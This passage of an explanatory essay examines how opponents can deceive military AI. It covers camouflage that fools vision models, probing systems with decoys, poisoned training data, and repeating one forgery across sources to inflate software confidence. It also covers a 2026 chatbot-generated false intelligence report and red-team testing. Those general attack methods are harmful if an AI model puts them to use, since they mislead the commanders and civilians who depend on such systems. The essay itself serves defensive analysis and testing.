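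The closest thing to field evidence about software comes from Russian airfields, where satellite photographs in 2023 showed bombers with car tyres laid over their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the next year that the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. That may be why Russia put them there, but her statement does not show how many missiles, if any, missed a bomber as a result.

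Trials give clearer results, though under easier conditions. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. It had learned what a walking person looks like, whereas a human sentry would have been suspicious of the box. The Go programs had a similar weakness.

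Other well-known examples are hypothetical. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagine a model trained to recognise tanks from pictures in desert camouflage. The enemy repaints its tanks in woodland colours so that the model will not recognise them. In their second example, the enemy paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, expecting them to be photographed, and the model learns to identify them by the star. In wartime the enemy removes the stars, or paints them on civilian vehicles so that the model will mark those vehicles as targets.

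They also describe how an enemy could study a system he has not captured, by sending out different types of vehicle and watching which ones it reacts to. He would lose some vehicles this way, but paint and plywood are cheap, so an opponent doesn't have to be rich to deceive an AI system. An Australian essay in The Forge proposes a strategy based on this, but doesn't test it. It argues that Australia, which can't match what larger powers spend on military AI, should specialise in defeating their systems by exploiting the systems' dependence on data and predictability.

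### Independent sensors and fast retraining

One remedy is to observe each target with more than one kind of sensor. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) recommends properly combining data from different sources and using more robust models, so that attacks require far more resources. A wooden tank may fool a camera, but it also needs a heater to fool a thermal sensor.

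The designer then has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. The figures below are invented and assume that the camera's errors are independent of the heat sensor's.

| The army fires when | Dummies it fires at | Real, camouflaged vehicles it fires at |
|---|---|---|
| the camera reports a tank | 60% | 50% |
| the heat sensor reports a tank | 30% | 80% |
| either does | 72% | 90% |
| both do | 18% | 40% |

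Suppose there are 20 dummies and 20 real vehicles, and every missile hits its target. An army that fires on either report uses about 32 missiles to destroy 18 real vehicles. One that waits for both reports uses about 12 to destroy 8. Waiting uses fewer missiles per real vehicle destroyed but leaves more than half of the real vehicles intact, so the better rule depends on how many missiles the army has and how dangerous the vehicles are. The case for waiting would be much stronger if some of the dummies were instead buses full of civilians.

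A second sensor also adds weight and uses power, which matters far more on a cheap drone than on a ship. Kunertova expects limits on cost, weight and endurance to make any extra protection hard to introduce, because armies are trying to fight with cheaper weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* adds that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make another worse.

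Fast retraining helps against unforeseen disguises. Suppose a model recognises 90% of vehicles in a familiar disguise and 50% in a new one, and the enemy changes disguise every 30 days. If the army needs 10 days to collect pictures and retrain the model, the model recognises 77% of vehicles on average. If the army also spends 10 days testing each new version, the average falls to 63%. If the whole process takes more than 30 days, the enemy changes disguise again before the new version is ready.

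Even so, skipping the tests is risky, because an army that retrains quickly on pictures from the battlefield is learning from whatever the enemy chooses to show it. The red-star trick works this way. A compromise is to run a short, fixed set of checks on every version, including checks with pictures of civilian vehicles and of the old disguises, and to keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. The army also needs people who can do this near the front, as Ukraine has. Zhang and colleagues recommend support teams that can respond quickly to attacks on AI.

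### Mixed sources in decision support

A decision-support system gathers and ranks information for a commander, who makes the decision. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, helped with targeting decisions in the war with Iran. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that such systems usually become more useful as they take in more data, which encourages armed forces to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information. Combining these sources also gives an opponent more places to insert false information.

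Some sources are harder to corrupt than others. An opponent has to build a convincing dummy on the ground or break into a protected network to falsify a military satellite picture, but can falsify a public source by posting a forged shipping document or an AI-generated photograph. If the software combines everything into one summary, the commander may not be able to tell which parts came from a classified sensor and which came from a public post.

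Kunertova interviewed experts and held a workshop on how opponents would attack military AI. Participants thought the most likely methods were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation that the software can't fit into any pattern, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered computing hardware the least vulnerable part of a system and people the most vulnerable, because people fall for deceptive messages and lose skills they no longer practise. These findings are based on informed opinion rather than a count of attacks. Three of the four methods don't require any access to the model.

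Corrupted data is most dangerous when software treats copies of the same item as independent reports. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries illegal weapons parts, and a certain kind of report is ten times as likely for a ship that carries them as for one that doesn't. One report raises the chance that a ship carries them to about 1%, and three independent reports raise it to about 50%. If all three repeat one forged document, the chance should stay at 1% or less, but software that counts them as independent will report 50%. An opponent can exploit this by publishing the same lie in several places.

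Provenance checks are meant to prevent this mistake. For each item, the system records where it came from, who has altered it and what it relies on, and gives little weight to anything it can't trace. These checks cause delays and lose information. An anonymous photograph of a missile launcher may be genuine and urgent, but a strict system will discount it. Analysts also have to enter the records, which they may neglect when they are busiest. The checks also can't catch a false document from a trusted source that an opponent has bribed or hacked.

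These checks cover what the system reads while in use. An opponent may also have corrupted its training data, which the laboratory experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest is possible. Tracing today's reports would not reveal that corruption.

### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 looks like a case of corrupted data. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The later accounts, including the AFP story in The Straits Times, retell theirs, so they all rely on CNN's unnamed sources.

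Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account, in which an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

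According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the report. They realized a chatbot had produced its contents and called off the operation.

None of these accounts suggests that China, Iran or anyone else planted false information. On the evidence so far, the chatbot made a mistake and the analyst didn't notice. Homeland Security Newswire cites the incident as an example of the risks of combining different sources, and it is a fair example of how such a system can mislead its users.

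An opponent could still learn from this case. If an invented conclusion can get aircraft launched, a well-made forgery probably can too. Officials might have found a forgery harder to recognise, because it would have come with supporting documents. The standard format also hid a warning sign by making the report look like any other to commanders.

Ordinary human procedure stopped the operation, but only at a late stage. Checking the report before it went out would have wasted less effort. The analyst could have attached the original manifest entry and stated which conclusions came from a chatbot, and a second analyst could have compared those conclusions with the entry. A half-hour delay for this would be minor when the proposed action is boarding a Chinese ship, but too long for a warning of incoming missiles, so commanders have to decide beforehand which reports need the check. CNN's sources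 said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the US armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them.

### Attack or malfunction

If a military AI system fails during a crisis, its owner may not know whether an opponent caused the failure. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, used five scenarios to consider what could follow. Because it relied on scenarios, its conclusions don't cover how often these outcomes occur.

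The study found that militaries could miscalculate because it is hard to tell an attack from a malfunction and hard to identify the attacker. Militant groups and other non-state attackers make identification harder still. The risk is particularly serious where conventional and nuclear forces share the same communications. An opponent who meant only to disrupt a conventional operation might accidentally disable part of the nuclear command system, and the other side could take this for the start of a nuclear attack.

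Suppose a system breaks down on its own in 2% of months, and an opponent disables it in 1%. When it fails, there is a one in three chance that an opponent was responsible. If better engineering cuts ordinary breakdowns to 0.2%, the chance rises to five in six. The owner can then identify attacks with more confidence, but may be quicker to retaliate over one of the remaining breakdowns. More reliable systems cause fewer false alarms, but the owner still needs a way to talk to the other side. RAND recommends communication channels, along with agreed red lines, recovery plans and fallback options.

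RAND also found that AI systems can make a country's defences less credible to allies and enemies merely by seeming vulnerable. This gives governments a reason to hide weaknesses, though RAND wants allies to share information about attacks. Kunertova similarly advises NATO to show that it can recover from attacks while keeping the details of its sensitive AI systems from opponents. Kerckhoffs's objection to secret designs applies here, since the enemy can recover some of the models from the battlefield.

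Kunertova argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability, because opponents already hack networks, jam signals and deceive observers. She thinks NATO can manage most of the risk with disciplined computer security and dependable power supplies, but commanders who rely on AI to see and decide lose more when it fails. RAND is more worried about the technology. It thinks that attacks on AI may give the offence an advantage over the defence, and it wants governments to treat them as a threat to strategic stability as well as a technical problem.

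The two positions are mostly compatible. Disguising a tank to fool a model is much like disguising it to fool a pilot, so many old precautions still work. But a thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake, which a thousand pilots would not. The claim that the threat is "not new in kind" therefore supports reusing existing defences, but it doesn't justify expecting losses of the usual size.

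Kunertova's workshop also considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones. Participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and they considered it unacceptable to disable the drones' electronics with a nuclear explosion over NATO territory. They thought escalation would depend on the targets, the damage and the number of casualties, not on whether the attacker had used AI. This is more reassuring about deliberate attacks than about mistakes. Kunertova agrees with RAND that failures can be hard to distinguish from interference, and fast, opaque systems leave people less time to work out which has occurred.

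### Testing against an opponent

Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an input can mislead a model, but they have seldom tested this in battlefield-like conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called SABER to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems in realistic operational tests. The usual test settings are "relatively pristine", according to a description of SABER reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A disguise that works on a laboratory photograph may fail in rain or at an odd angle, so realistic tests could show that some attacks are less of a threat than they seem, as well as finding new ones.

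The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also judges weapons independently of the people who buy them. By law, operational tests take place under realistic combat conditions, and a major weapons programme can't go into full production without one. A manual of December 2024 sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the manual but not the law, and the law's testing requirement is unlikely to cover a chatbot used by analysts, because it applies to major weapons programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The smaller office can still write good rules, but it can attend fewer tests, while the department is trying to introduce new models within 30 days.

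Daniels thinks testing already lags behind the technology. He wants red teams to expose AI to battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. They would test image recognition with disguises the developers have not seen, and decision support by planting false documents in public sources and checking whether the documents reach a commander's summary.

The people who run an exercise largely decide what testers may do. The controllers of Millennium Challenge ended up scripting the red team's moves. In a test of AI, the red team should get a copy of the model well in advance, since a real enemy would get one by capturing a drone. It should be free to attack the links and data sources as well as the model, and the organisers should report what happened before they restore anything.

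The drawback of such a test is that troops may spend days without the system they came to practise with, but they also learn to work without it. Daniels wants soldiers to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", and a soldier who has watched a red team defeat a system has a better idea of when to trust it.
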